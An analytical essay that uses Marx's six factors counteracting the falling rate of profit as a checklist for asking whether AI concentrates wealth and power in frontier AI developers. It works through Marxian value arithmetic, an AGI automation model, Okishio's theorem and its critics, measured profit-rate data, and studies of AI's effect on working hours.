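# Marx's six counteracting factors as a checklist for whether AI concentrates wealth and power in a few developers

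## Marx's falling rate of profit and the six factors he set against it

If artificial intelligence (AI) makes labour much more productive, the gain may go to workers as higher wages, to customers as lower prices, or as profit to the firms that use AI. It may also go to the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If these developers keep most of the gain, they could come to hold a large part of the world's wealth, and perhaps the political power that wealth can buy.

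The German philosopher and economist Karl Marx (1818–1883) argued that the average rate of profit across an economy tends to fall as machines replace workers. Chapter 14 of *Capital Vol. III*, which his collaborator Friedrich Engels published in 1894, lists six factors that slow the fall. Each factor lets owners of capital earn more from a given outlay, for instance through longer hours or cheaper machines, and AI could plausibly bring about several of them. One can therefore ask whether each factor would enrich AI developers. Marx himself used the list to explain why profits had fallen so slowly, not to predict which capitalists would get rich.

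### The terms

Marx divides capital by what it buys. Constant capital (c) is the money a firm spends on machines, buildings, energy and materials, and variable capital (v) is the money it spends on wages. The names come from his theory of value, in which a product is worth the labour time society normally needs to make it, including the labour in the machines and materials used. A machine that took 1,000 hours to build and wears out after 10,000 shirts passes on a tenth of an hour to each shirt. Marx calls this part of capital constant because it adds nothing beyond its own value.

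In Marx's theory, workers differ from machines because the value they add is separate from what they cost. Suppose a worker adds eight hours of value in a day, while the goods the day's wage buys took four hours to make. The employer keeps the other four. Marx calls this excess surplus value (s) and treats it as the source of all profit. The wage normally covers what he calls the value of labour power, the cost of what workers need to live and keep working at their society's usual standard.

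Three ratios do the rest of the work. The rate of exploitation, which Marx also calls the rate of surplus value, is s/v, and for the worker above it is four hours over four, or 100%. The organic composition of capital is c/v, the amount that goes on machines and materials for each unit of wages, as the technique in use dictates. The rate of profit is s/(c+v), surplus value over all the capital advanced. Dividing top and bottom by v ties them together:

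rate of profit = (s/v) ÷ (c/v + 1)

So the rate of profit goes up when exploitation rises and down when the organic composition rises.

Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the labour theory of value, and Marxists dispute whether the law of falling profit follows from it. These disputes affect the individual factors less than they affect the law, because a firm that pays lower wages or buys cheaper machines earns a better return whether or not the labour theory of value is true.

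### Why the rate falls

The process begins with one firm that wants to undersell its rivals. Chapter 15 of *Capital Vol. III* gives an example in shillings. Each unit of a product uses up ½s. of machinery, 17½s. of materials and 2s. of wages, and the workers add another 2s. of surplus value. The unit costs 20s. to make and sells for 22s., a profit of 10%. A new machine then halves the labour but trebles the wear on machinery, so the cost stays at 20s. and no capitalist has a reason to install it.

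If the wear only doubles, to 1s., and the other numbers stay the same, the cost falls to 19½s. The first firm to install the machine can still sell at about 22s. and make 2½s. a unit, or nearly 13%. Its rivals have to follow. Once most of them have the machine, society normally needs less labour to make the product, and the price falls to the new value of 20½s. (1s. of wear, 17½s. of materials, 1s. of wages, 1s. of surplus value). A firm that keeps the old method still spends 20s. and makes only ½s., while a firm with the machine makes 1s. on 19½s., about 5%. So every firm installs the machine and ends up with roughly half its original rate of profit.

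The example assumes that the whole economy mechanises in the same way. If only one industry did so, capital would leave it until its rate of profit matched the average again, and all industries would share the loss. The example also assumes that workers go on receiving half of the value they add, and much of the dispute about the law is over that assumption. If it holds, the rate can fall even when every firm acts sensibly, and the outcome is, in Marx's phrase, "wholly independent of the will of the capitalist".

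In Marx's argument, the rate of profit falls because only labour adds surplus value. Chapter 13 of *Capital Vol. III* shows this with a short series of examples. Wages stay at £100 and the rate of exploitation at 100%, so surplus value is always £100, and only spending on machines and materials grows.

| c | v | s | c + v | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.5 | 66⅔% |
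| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 2 | 33⅓% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 3 | 25% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 4 | 20% |

The workers in the last row are no less exploited than those in the first, but their employers have tied up more than three times as much capital to obtain the same surplus.

AI seems at first to fit this story because it replaces spending on wages with spending on chips, data centres and electricity. The economist Branko Milanovic infers in Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI implies a very high c/v, and that a very small v leaves a very small s however high the rate of exploitation. An example economy illustrates this, starting with a total capital of 100, split into 80c + 20v, that yields 20s. Marx also uses these figures in chapter 13.

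| | c | v | s | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| After AI | 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10% |

In the second row, the wage bill has halved and spending on machines has risen by 10. The rate of exploitation is 100% in both rows, so the rate of profit falls entirely because the organic composition rises. The rate of profit is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or a fifth, in the first row and 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or a tenth, in the second. Changing one number in the second row at a time is a simple way to test any counteracting factor. If s rises or c falls, the rate of profit rises again.

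Total profit can rise even as the rate of profit falls. Marx imagines an economy that grows, in millions, from 4c + 2v + 2s to 15c + 3v + 3s. The rate of profit halves, from 33⅓% to 16⅔%, while total profit rises by half. In the same way, the owners of the example economy would earn more than before AI once their capital grew past 200, even at a rate of 10%. Marx thought this was the normal course of things, which is a reason not to read the law as a prediction that capitalists get poorer.

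### The six factors

After thirty years of rapid mechanisation, Marx thought economists should explain why the rate of profit had not fallen further and faster, rather than why it was falling. In chapter 14, he attributed this to six counteracting factors.

1. More intense exploitation. Employers lengthen the working day or speed up the work, and the same number of workers yields more surplus value, often with little extra machinery. Marx also counts the hiring of women and children, which sets a whole family to work for capital.
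2. Wages below the value of labour power. Employers pay workers less than they need to live at the normal standard and keep the difference.
3. Cheaper constant capital. The productivity that fills factories with machines also cheapens the machines and the materials, so c grows more slowly than the physical mass of equipment. A modern spinner works up enormously more cotton than a spinner at the wheel did, but the value of that cotton has not grown in proportion.
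4. A surplus of workers, which Marx calls relative over-population. Machines throw people out of work. Because these people are cheap to hire, some trades carry on with hand labour, and new trades, luxuries above all, start up with many workers and few machines. Their high profits raise the average.
5. Foreign trade. Imports cheapen materials, which lowers c, and workers' necessities, which raises s/v. Capital that investors place abroad, particularly in colonies, may also earn more than it would at home.
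6. The growth of share capital. Shareholders in very large enterprises with heavy equipment, which in Marx's day meant railways, make do with a modest dividend. Marx leaves their capital out of the sum when he works out the average rate, which would otherwise be lower.

Marx hedged the list, describing the factors as only "the most general counterbalancing forces". He mentioned the depression of wages "only empirically" because he thought it belonged to a study of competition that *Capital* does not contain, although he ranked it among the most important checks on the fall. He added share capital as a supplement, after drawing the chapter's general conclusion, and said he could not treat it more fully for the present.

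The qualification that matters most for AI is that several of the factors also speed up the fall. An employer who intensifies work by giving each worker more machines to mind also raises c/v. In Marx's example, one worker does the work of two but can replace three. The rate of exploitation rises, yet the employer gets the surplus labour of two workers instead of three. Foreign trade likewise cheapens inputs at first, then lets firms expand and mechanise further. Marx also includes the temporary extra profit of a firm with a new invention among the influences that check the fall but eventually speed it up. The firm in the shilling example earned nearly 13% because it moved first, but its move also starts the general decline.

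It is uncertain how much of the list's neatness is Marx's own. He left Volume III as drafts, mainly a manuscript of 1864–65, and in the preface to *Capital Vol. III* Engels describes piecing the opening chapters together from unfinished material. The original manuscript became available in 1993, which let scholars compare it with Engels' edition. Heinrich (1996), in *Engels' Edition of the Third Volume of Capital and Marx's Original Manuscript*, found that Engels had altered headings, inserted sub-headings, and moved, cut and added text, which affected the theory of crises in particular. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the number six or the order of the factors, but the mechanisms do not depend on either.

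Later Marxists added to Marx's six factors. The Polish-German economist Henryk Grossman believed that falling profitability would eventually break capitalism down, so he had to explain why this had not already happened. His *Law of the Accumulation and Breakdown* (1929) keeps most of Marx's factors and adds many. Capital can turn over faster, so that the same sum can be used more often in a year. The automatic brake on German railways, for instance, saved around 100 million marks a year through smaller crews and quicker freight. Industrialists can reduce the rent taken by landlords and the profit taken by merchants. Slumps and wars destroy capital values, and the surviving capitalists then earn their surplus on a smaller base. A growing population supplies more workers. Grossman also describes a second group of factors that work through the world market.

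Grossman held that all of these reduce to two effects, a lower value of constant capital or a higher rate of surplus value, which are the two terms in the formula above. This is a useful simplification, but it does not quite cover his own list. When a steel trust stops using merchants and sells direct, it keeps profit that used to go to them, but the value of c does not fall and the rate of surplus value does not rise.

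### Whose profit

The case of the merchants shows why it is difficult to use any such list to study concentration. The rate of profit is an average over all capital, and Marx says in chapter 13 that his law holds regardless of how the various claimants divide the surplus. One group's income can therefore grow while the rate falls, as in an example from chapter 15. A capital of 1,000 earns 50%, of which landowners take 20 points as rent. The capital then grows to 4,000 and the rate of profit drops to 25%, but industrial profit and interest together fall from 30 points to 12, which leaves 13 for rent. The landowners' income rises from 200 to 520 even though the rate of profit has halved.

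After AI, the example economy has a profit of 10 on a capital of 100. Suppose AI developers own 10 of that capital and everyone else owns 90. If all earn the average rate of 10%, the developers get 1. If the developers can charge enough for their models to get 6, they earn 60% on their capital, while the rest earn 4 on 90, a little over 4%. Since c, v, s and the average rate are the same in both cases, the average doesn't show who gained. That would still be true if one of the factors raised it back to 20%.

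The checklist therefore adds three questions to each of Marx's factors: whether AI triggers it, who receives the gain, and whether the gain lasts and brings power. Marx did not ask these questions, and neither does Ugalde (2026) in the closest recent work, *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics*, a report for the Centre for International and Defence Policy at Queen's University in Canada. Ugalde applies "counter-tendencies" to the AI boom, but takes them from Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966), which is concerned with where an economy can put profits it has trouble reinvesting. The three outlets are spending by privileged groups and institutions, investment that feeds on itself, and the swelling of a single sector. Ugalde uses them to argue that the boom postpones a crisis and makes it worse.

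A factor counts only if AI causes it, which excludes trends that would have happened anyway. For example, wages can lag because of interest rates or trade policy, and that lag would not count even if it fit Marx's second factor.

The gain can go to particular firms or their customers, as well as to workers or capitalists in general. Cheaper compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity on which AI models run, lowers costs for a frontier developer and its competitors, and if they pass the saving on, customers benefit. Among the six factors, Marx dwells on the profit of a particular firm or country only when he discusses foreign trade, where he compares an exporter from an advanced country to a manufacturer who uses an invention before others do.

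That manufacturer's advantage runs out, which is why the third question asks about time. Some gains also have a ceiling, even for capital as a whole. The physicist Rafael Sorkin worked this out in a small model. Sorkin (2017), in *An equation for a time-dependent profit rate*, takes the labour theory of value as a hypothesis and assumes a closed economy that reinvests all its profit. Write π for the rate of profit, here measured on fixed capital alone, and σ for the part of the working day that goes to the capitalists. A σ of one half is the same as a rate of exploitation of 100%. Sorkin then derives:

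growth rate of π = growth rate of σ + β − π

Here β is the growth rate of total hours worked plus the growth rate of productivity. The −π at the end represents Marx's law, since reinvested profit adds to capital and lowers the rate of profit. The other terms are counteracting factors. σ can never exceed one, because employers cannot keep more than the whole working day, and the day itself has only 24 hours, so harder exploitation and longer hours can each raise the rate of profit only for a while. Over the long run π settles near β, so only growth in the workforce or in productivity can sustain it.

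Sorkin gives the example of an economy that has grown tenfold in seventy years, with β averaging 2.5% a year and σ averaging one half. If its capitalists stopped paying wages altogether, so that σ jumped to one, then under his formula the rate of profit could reach at most about 5.6%. It would then drift back towards β, even if wages stayed at zero.

These limits apply to capital as a whole, and the model does not include individual firms. One company can keep gaining at others' expense long after the average has stopped rising. Whether a frontier developer's gains last long enough to bring power therefore depends largely on what keeps rivals from copying them.

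## How AI could lower the rate of profit, and why it may not

Marx's six factors have something to counteract only if the rate of profit is under pressure to fall. In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), the computer scientist Song argues that AI will create this pressure. Song models an economy in which firms gradually hand work over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

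### A model in which AI lowers the rate

The economy has L units of work to do. AI does a share a of them, and workers do the remaining (1 − a)L. Each unit of labour adds value f and costs a wage w, so

surplus value = (f − w)(1 − a)L

Firms already own buildings and equipment worth c₀, and they pay m for every unit of work they hand over to AI. This gives

capital = c₀ + m·a·L + w(1 − a)L

The rate of profit is the first quantity divided by the second. Suppose that f = 2, w = 1, L = 100, c₀ = 100 and m = 0.5. Workers then receive half of the value they add, and AI does the same work for half the wage.

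| Share of work done by AI (a) | Surplus value | Existing equipment | Spending on AI | Wages | Total capital | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 175 | 28.6% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 45 | 10 | 155 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 0% |

Firms save money in every row, since their total capital shrinks from 200 to 150, but the rate of profit falls because surplus value shrinks much faster. Cheaper AI would barely raise the rate. Even if AI were free, firms that had automated 90% of the work would earn a profit of only 10 on capital of 110, or 9%.

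Song proves that this holds generally. The slope of the rate of profit with respect to a is −(f − w)·L·(c₀ + m·L) ÷ capital². This is negative as long as workers add more than they cost (f > w), so each step of automation lowers the rate. Firms still automate, for the same reason as in Marx's shilling example.

Song's proof holds c₀ constant while AI spreads, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. If AI were free and the existing equipment also lost 90% of its value, then at 90% automation firms would earn a profit of 10 on capital of 20, and the rate of profit would return to 50%. So the model fits an economy in which AI becomes cheap but buildings, power stations and machine tools do not.

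Two other developments could offset the fall. New kinds of work may appear, which makes L grow. Song finds that the amount of work left for people shrinks whenever

yearly increase in a ÷ (1 − a) > yearly growth rate of L

Suppose AI takes over another 2% of all work each year. When people still do half of the work, the total amount of work has to grow by about 4% a year to keep them all employed. When they do a tenth, it has to grow by about 20% a year. Song's new kinds of work resemble the new trades in Marx's fourth factor.

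Employers could also keep more of the value that workers add. In the table's second row, the wage would have to fall from 1 to 0.5 to bring the rate of profit back to 50%, which would raise the rate of exploitation to 300%. In the third row, even if workers were unpaid, profit would be only 20 on a capital of 145, or 14%. This is the same limit as in Sorkin's model, and by this point few workers are left to add value.

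Song also simulates the whole transition with invented parameters, so the order of events is informative but the dates mean little. Total work grows by 1% per period, and AI at first costs more than four times the wage. The rate of profit rises from 86% to 92% by period 26. By then AI could do 79% of the work, but firms have handed over almost none of it because people are still cheaper. AI costs the same as labour from period 31 and could do 99% of the work by period 40. Firms hand over that much only in period 49, when the rate of profit is under 5%. A rising rate of profit in the early years of AI would therefore not refute the model.

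*Marxism, logic, and the law of the tendency* (Hirsch, 2021) shows how much the law depends on exploitation by setting out what it needs to work as a proof. If c/v grows without limit and s/v stays below some ceiling b, the rate of profit is at most b ÷ (c/v) and must approach zero. Hirsch sees no reason for a ceiling on s/v, because even a highly productive worker need only be paid enough to stay healthy and competent. He also doubts that c/v must rise forever, since firms can raise productivity by spending on skills, which he counts as variable capital.

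The case of the unpaid workers partly answers Hirsch. In that case s/v is infinite, yet the rate of profit is still low because surplus value cannot exceed the total value that workers add. But this answer works only if workers are the sole source of value, and Hirsch prefers to measure everything by what goods exchange for.

### Whether AI could add value itself

Song's model assumes that AI passes on its own cost and adds no new value, so the last row of the table has a zero however much the AI produces.

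Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, question the assumption from within Marxism. Marx reserved labour for human beings because people imagine what they will make, learn from mistakes and can do almost any kind of work. He classed working animals with machines. Non's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed review of the book, explains that by this standard an AI system that does one narrow task does not perform labour, however inventive it is. This applies even to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016 with moves that experts would have called creative in a person. An AGI, however, would have the generality that Marx thought only people had, so he would need a reason other than its abilities to say that it does not perform labour.

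The book reviewed in Khreiche (2020, *Book Review*) argues that being able to work would not be enough for a machine to create value, because value in Marx's theory also depends on a social relation. Wage workers are free to sell their capacity to work, and they have to sell it because they own nothing else to live on. If a firm buys an AGI, the AGI is constant capital like any other machine. It would become variable capital only if it could sell its own work, as a legal person, and had to do so to pay for its electricity and computing power. This line of thought ends in a capitalism without human workers. In that event, the book describes humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital" (quoted in Khreiche, 2020).

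By this test, today's AI systems are not labour power, because developers own them and sell access to them. The book's argument therefore does not contradict Song's assumption for AI as a product. An AGI that earned wages would also be bad for its developer's business, because the developer could no longer sell the AGI's work as its own.

Marxists who deny that machines create value disagree about why. Ian Wright, in Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), argues that only people have the creative and adaptive powers to find new ways of getting more out of less. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this argument makes the theory depend on the state of technology, and points out that Wright expects advanced AI to create value eventually.

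Ross relies on competition instead. If a robot makes goods worth more than it cost to build, investors will build more of these robots until the price of the goods falls to the cost of the robot, leaving no profit. Ross applies the same argument to a robot that can copy itself. It works ten hours a day, spends four on its own upkeep and reproduction, and makes a widget in the other six. Since the robot costs nothing to produce, competition drives the price of the widget to zero, and the owner has plenty of widgets but no profit. Workers are different, in Ross's account, because capitalists as a class control the means of production and workers must sell their labour to live.

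Investors would stop building robots once the return fell below what they could earn elsewhere, so the price would settle where robots earn the average rate of profit. Competition explains why robots earn no more than the average, but Ross needs the labour theory of value to explain where the average comes from, and he says he is not trying to prove that theory. His argument also assumes that anyone can build more robots. If chips, power and sites for data centres are scarce, the price of what AI produces can stay above its cost for as long as the scarcity lasts.

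Ross also considers a capitalist with a monopoly on a robot. This owner can charge whatever the product would cost without the robot and keep the difference, which comes out of competitors' profits. So even if Song is right that AI adds no value, a frontier developer can become very rich. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also distinguishes creating value from capturing it, but from the opposite starting point. It argues that once AI can reproduce cognitive work with little human labour, the labour in a product no longer explains its price or its contribution to welfare.

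### Okishio's theorem

Another objection to the law depends only on costs and prices, not on what creates value. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same, and firms adopt a new technique only when it cuts their costs at current prices, adopting it cannot lower the general rate of profit.

To see why, suppose an economy produces only corn, which serves as both seed and wages. Under the old technique, a unit of corn takes 0.5 units of seed and one hour of labour. The new technique takes 0.6 units of seed and half an hour of labour.

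| Technique | Wage per hour | Seed (c) | Wages (v) | Profit (s) | c/v | s/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 67% | 25% |
| New | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 167% | 33.3% |
| New | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| New | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 67% | 19% |

At a wage of 0.3, the organic composition more than doubles, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit still rises. An hour of work now yields 0.8 units of corn after replacing the seed, up from 0.5, and the whole increase goes to the employer. In this economy, the rate of profit is 1 ÷ cost − 1, and a firm adopts the technique only if it lowers the cost, so the rate must rise. With many goods, a cheaper product in one industry changes costs in the others, and Okishio needed matrix algebra to show that the result still holds. The theorem does not apply to industries,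 such as luxuries, whose products neither workers nor other industries need.

Marx's law holds in the last row, where workers receive the same share of the new corn as before. The rate of exploitation stays at 67% and the rate of profit falls to 19%. Marx's examples hold the workers' share constant, while Okishio holds constant what the wage can buy. The rate of profit falls below its old level only if the wage rises above 0.4, meaning that workers get more than a third of the extra corn per hour. Defenders of the theorem can add that even then the machine does not cause the fall, since a firm with the old technique would earn only 2% at the last row's wage of 0.48.

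Whether AI lowers the rate of profit therefore depends largely on whether wages keep up with productivity. Song's baseline assumes that they do, because it holds the rate of exploitation constant. The workers who remain always earn half the value they add, and that wage buys more as goods become cheaper. An AI that can replace those workers would make it hard for them to win such raises, so Okishio's assumption of a constant real wage is more natural for highly capable AI.

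The two approaches disagree most about full automation. If the new technique needed 0.6 units of seed and no labour, its owner would turn 0.6 into 1 and earn 67%. In Song's model the rate would be zero. An investor would probably side with Okishio, because the owner ends up with more seed than they used. But Okishio's theorem is consistent with part of Marx's argument. If wages were zero, the old technique would earn 100% and the new one 67%, so replacing labour with materials lowers the maximum rate of profit. The actual rate can still rise, but only up to that lower maximum.

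The best-known Marxist reply to Okishio comes from the temporal single-system school, whose leading exponent is the economist Andrew Kliman. Okishio values inputs and output at the same prices. Kliman objects that firms buy their inputs before they sell their output, and that prices fall in between when innovation is rapid.

The corn economy can show what difference this makes if prices are measured by labour time. Under the old technique, a unit of corn is worth two hours of labour, one passed on from the seed and one added by the worker. A firm that switches to the new technique buys seed and pays wages at the old price, so the 0.75 units of corn it advances are worth 1.5 hours. The harvest contains 1.2 hours from the seed and 0.5 hours of new labour, or 1.7 in all. The firm has a third more corn than it started with, but its profit in labour time is 0.2 hours on 1.5, or 13%, compared with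 the original 25%.

If nothing else changed, the price would settle and the rate of profit would recover to 19%, 24% and 27% over the next three harvests, eventually approaching Okishio's 33.3%. But Kliman argues that new techniques keep arriving, so conditions never stay the same. If the price fell by 10% every year, a firm that harvested a third more corn than it put in would earn 20% a year indefinitely.

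David Laibman, a Marxist economist who defends the theorem, first argued that the rate measured in labour time would move towards the physical rate as old equipment wore out. He later accepted that the two could diverge forever, but maintained that the theorem had always concerned only the physical rate. Kliman and Alan Freeman replied that economists had always used the theorem as a refutation of Marx, whose law is about value.

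Kliman's reply shows that the rate of profit can fall while firms cut costs and wages stand still, but not that it must. The result also depends on whether prices are measured in labour time or in money. With inflation, a price can fall in labour time and still rise in money, and firms borrow and repay in money. The reply is strongest for equipment whose money price drops quickly, as the price of AI chips may, because a firm that bought its chips last year then has to compete with one that buys them for less today.

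The remaining question is whether s/v or c/v rises faster. Michael Heinrich, who compared Engels' edition with Marx's manuscript, holds that this cannot be proved and that the law therefore fails. Villarreal (2026), in *The Capitalist in the 21st Century*, replies that a law does not need such a proof, because competition always pushes firms to invest more, whereas nothing in capitalism pushes the division between wages and profit steadily in one direction. British records since 1830 fit this, with a labour share that is stable or rising over the long run. Villarreal concedes that AGI could change the pattern by raising exploitation, although he thinks this would cause acute political trouble and does not regard it as inherent in capitalism. This concession matters for AI because the British record comes from machines that could not do every job.

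### Measured rates of profit

Economists who test this with data must first decide how to value firms' equipment. Kliman divides corporate profits by what firms originally paid for it. According to Roberts in *Marx's formulae confirmed*, Kliman considers this measure the closest to Marx's formula. It also fits Kliman's reply to Okishio. Another widely used series, by Deepankar Basu and Evan Wasner, values equipment at what it would cost to replace today. When equipment is getting cheaper, its replacement cost is lower than its original cost, so this series shows a higher rate of profit.

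Villarreal uses US national accounts to calculate the rate of profit as net profits divided by wages plus a year's wear on equipment. The rate falls from about 50% in 1929 to 26% in 1980 and then recovers slightly. These levels are high because the denominator leaves out most of the capital stock, so only the trend is comparable with other estimates.

Michael Roberts, a Marxist economist and longstanding defender of the law, uses the Basu-Wasner series. In his June 2026 post *Global profits*, he finds that the rate for the whole US economy has declined modestly since the late 1990s. Without finance, real estate, insurance and government, which he regards as unproductive, the rate fell sharply through the 2010s until 2020 and has risen since.

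The size of the measured decline depends on the end date. *Truth From Facts* (2026), a letter in Cosmonaut, which also published Wright and Ross, disputes the claim that the rate outside finance fell from 17.2% in 1997 to 11.5% in 2020. That series ends in the pandemic, and the letter argues that the US rate has stagnated rather than fallen. In an earlier dispute, Historical Materialism's *Michael Roberts on US Profit Rates* reports a recalculation of Roberts's figures up to 2014 that reached the same numbers but did not support some of the trends he saw in them.

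Estimates for the world as a whole favour Marx more clearly, though they stop before the AI boom. Basu, Huato and colleagues (2025), in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, find a steep decline until 1980 and a weaker one from then until 2019. The reasons are easier to see if one splits the rate of profit in two:

profit ÷ capital = (profit ÷ output) × (output ÷ capital)

Profit's share of output stands in for exploitation, and output per unit of capital moves opposite to the organic composition. According to Roberts, the study found that profit's share rose by about 0.25% a year while output per unit of capital fell by 0.8%, so the rate of profit fell by about 0.5% a year, or roughly a quarter over the whole period. *Was Marx Right?* (Rotta and Kumar, 2023) also finds that the world average rate of profit fell between 2000 and 2014, as capital intensity rose throughout and the rate of exploitation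 stopped rising after the financial crisis.

More recently, however, US profits have risen. Pre-tax corporate profits were $4.83 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, almost 23% more than a year earlier, according to GSFM's *Corporate Profits Before Taxes As A Share Of Nominal GDP* (2026). They made up 14.9% of GDP, the highest share since the series began in 1947. But the profit share is only the first part of the formula above. If firms are adding data centres faster than output grows, the second part, output relative to capital, is falling, and the rate of profit rises less than the profit share or not at all.

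It is also unclear how much of this recovery comes from AI replacing labour. Roberts attributes the recovery to a fall in the labour share to a historic low, but the recovery began around 2020, before most firms had any use for AI models. The investment strategist Ruchir Sharma, whom Roberts criticises, attributes more than half of corporate profits to government deficits. Sharma relies on an accounting identity associated with the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, in which total profits equal capitalists' consumption plus investment, the export surplus and the government deficit, minus workers' savings. Roberts answers that an identity cannot establish causation, and that profits drive investment rather than the reverse.

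If Sharma's reading of the identity is right, it applies to AI as well. When a company builds a data centre, its suppliers book the revenue immediately, but the company spreads the cost over several years. Spending on AI would then raise total profits before AI had replaced any workers. Some of the recent growth may come from this effect. GSFM credits AI investment with powering US growth and, immediately afterwards, discusses the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia.

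Roberts expects the US rate of profit to rise further if data centres allow firms to shed labour and cut their wage bills. In Song's model, shedding labour drives the rate towards zero. The forecasts are compatible if Roberts is describing the early years, when exploitation rises faster than the organic composition of capital, and Song is describing the end of the process, when hardly any workers are left to exploit. We cannot tell from 2026 evidence whether the process will go that far.

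Marx's factors still raise profit when the rate of profit is already rising, though there is then no fall for them to counteract. In the example economy, AI cuts the rate from 20% to 10%, so a factor that adds ten percentage points only restores the original rate. If AI had left the rate at 20%, the same factor would raise it to 30%, and owners would make 50% more profit on the same capital.

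## First factor: longer hours and harder work

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx treats the length of the working day, the intensity of work and its productiveness as separate causes of a change in surplus value. The worker in the earlier example adds eight hours of value in a day, of which the employer keeps four. If the day grows to ten hours and the daily wage stays the same, the employer keeps six. The employer also keeps six if the worker puts ten hours' worth of effort into eight hours for the same wage. If higher productiveness cuts the time needed to make the goods that workers live on from four hours to two, the employer can halve the wage and again keep six hours.

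These changes affect the rate of profit differently, as the example economy after AI shows.

| Change | c | v | s | s/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (eight-hour day) | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Ten-hour day, same daily wage | 90 | 10 | 15 | 150% | 15% |
| Ten-hour day, extra hours paid at the usual rate | 90 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100% | 12.2% |
| Eight-hour day, workers' goods cost half as much | 90 | 5 | 15 | 300% | 15.8% |
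| One worker replaces three and yields the surplus value of two | 96.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 200% | 6.7% |

Marx valued the longer day most as a check on falling profits because it keeps the same buildings and machines running for more hours. Cheaper subsistence looks slightly better in the table, but the table leaves out the mechanisation that farms and factories usually need to make food and clothing cheaper, which raises c/v across the economy. Faster work can also raise c/v. The last row shows Marx's case of one worker replacing three, assuming the employer spends the saved wages on machines. Exploitation doubles, but the rate of profit still falls by a third.

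The rule has exceptions. *Capital Vol. III Part III* mentions machines that run faster, which wear out sooner but cost no more relative to wages, and better working methods that need no new capital. A longer day also adds some cost because it uses up more materials. If materials made up 30 of the 90c, a ten-hour day would use another 7.5, and the rate of profit would reach 14% instead of 15%.

### Whether AI lengthens the working day

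The most detailed evidence for longer hours comes from American time diaries, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park et al., 2025) analyses the diaries of about 124,000 people outside the technology sector from 2004 to 2023. It uses a GPT model to score how closely each occupation's tasks match influential AI patents, then ranks occupations by score. Workers three-quarters of the way up the ranking worked 2.25 hours a week more than workers a quarter of the way up. Allowing for fixed differences between occupations cuts that gap by about half.

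Jiang and colleagues also compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, using a ranking of exposure to generative AI. Over the same distance in the ranking, weekly hours rose by an extra 3.75, about a tenth of the average, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. They cite a McKinsey survey in which only a third of organisations used generative AI in 2023. If nobody else changed their hours, workers at those organisations would each have had to add about 11 hours a week. Adoption was probably faster in the exposed occupations, which would lower that figure, but office hours were also still settling after the pandemic.

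More recent figures come from ActivTrak, which sells software for tracking what employees do on their computers. Its release, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), uses data on 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the working day spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours among AI users and 7.6 hours among non-users. These spans can include long breaks, so they do not measure hours worked. Heavy users did 18 more minutes of after-hours work a day, but the share of their day outside scheduled hours was almost the same as for non-users. A single comparison between users and non-users also cannot rule out that people who already work long days are the keenest to try AI.

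Studies that follow the same people over time, or ask them what changed, do not find longer working days. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who had adopted chatbots had the same earnings and recorded hours as comparable workers who had not. The estimates rule out average effects of more than 2% in either direction, including for daily users.

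AI seems to have shortened working time in South Korea. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers in mid-2025, found that AI cut users' working time by 3.8%, or 1.4% across the whole workforce. Workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. These employers paid the same wage for less labour, so in Marx's terms exploitation fell slightly.

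The Danish and American results may both be right. An unpaid evening at the laptop would appear in a time diary but probably not in an employer's records, and unpaid hours are the ones that raise s/v. Bargaining power may also matter. Most of the Danish workers negotiate with their employers every year, and Jiang and colleagues found a smaller increase in hours in the American labour markets where employers had to compete for staff. But the Danish records end in December 2024 and the American diaries in 2023, before most workers had AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. Only ActivTrak's data set is from 2026, and it has the weakest design.

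### Whether AI makes the work harder

Marx describes in *Capital Volume One* how work can grow more intense and productive while the working day shortens, and ActivTrak's annual report describes something similar. According to TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026), the average day of 163,638 employees became 2% shorter between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, multitasking rose by 12% and weekend work by more than 40%, while uninterrupted focus time fell to a three-year low.

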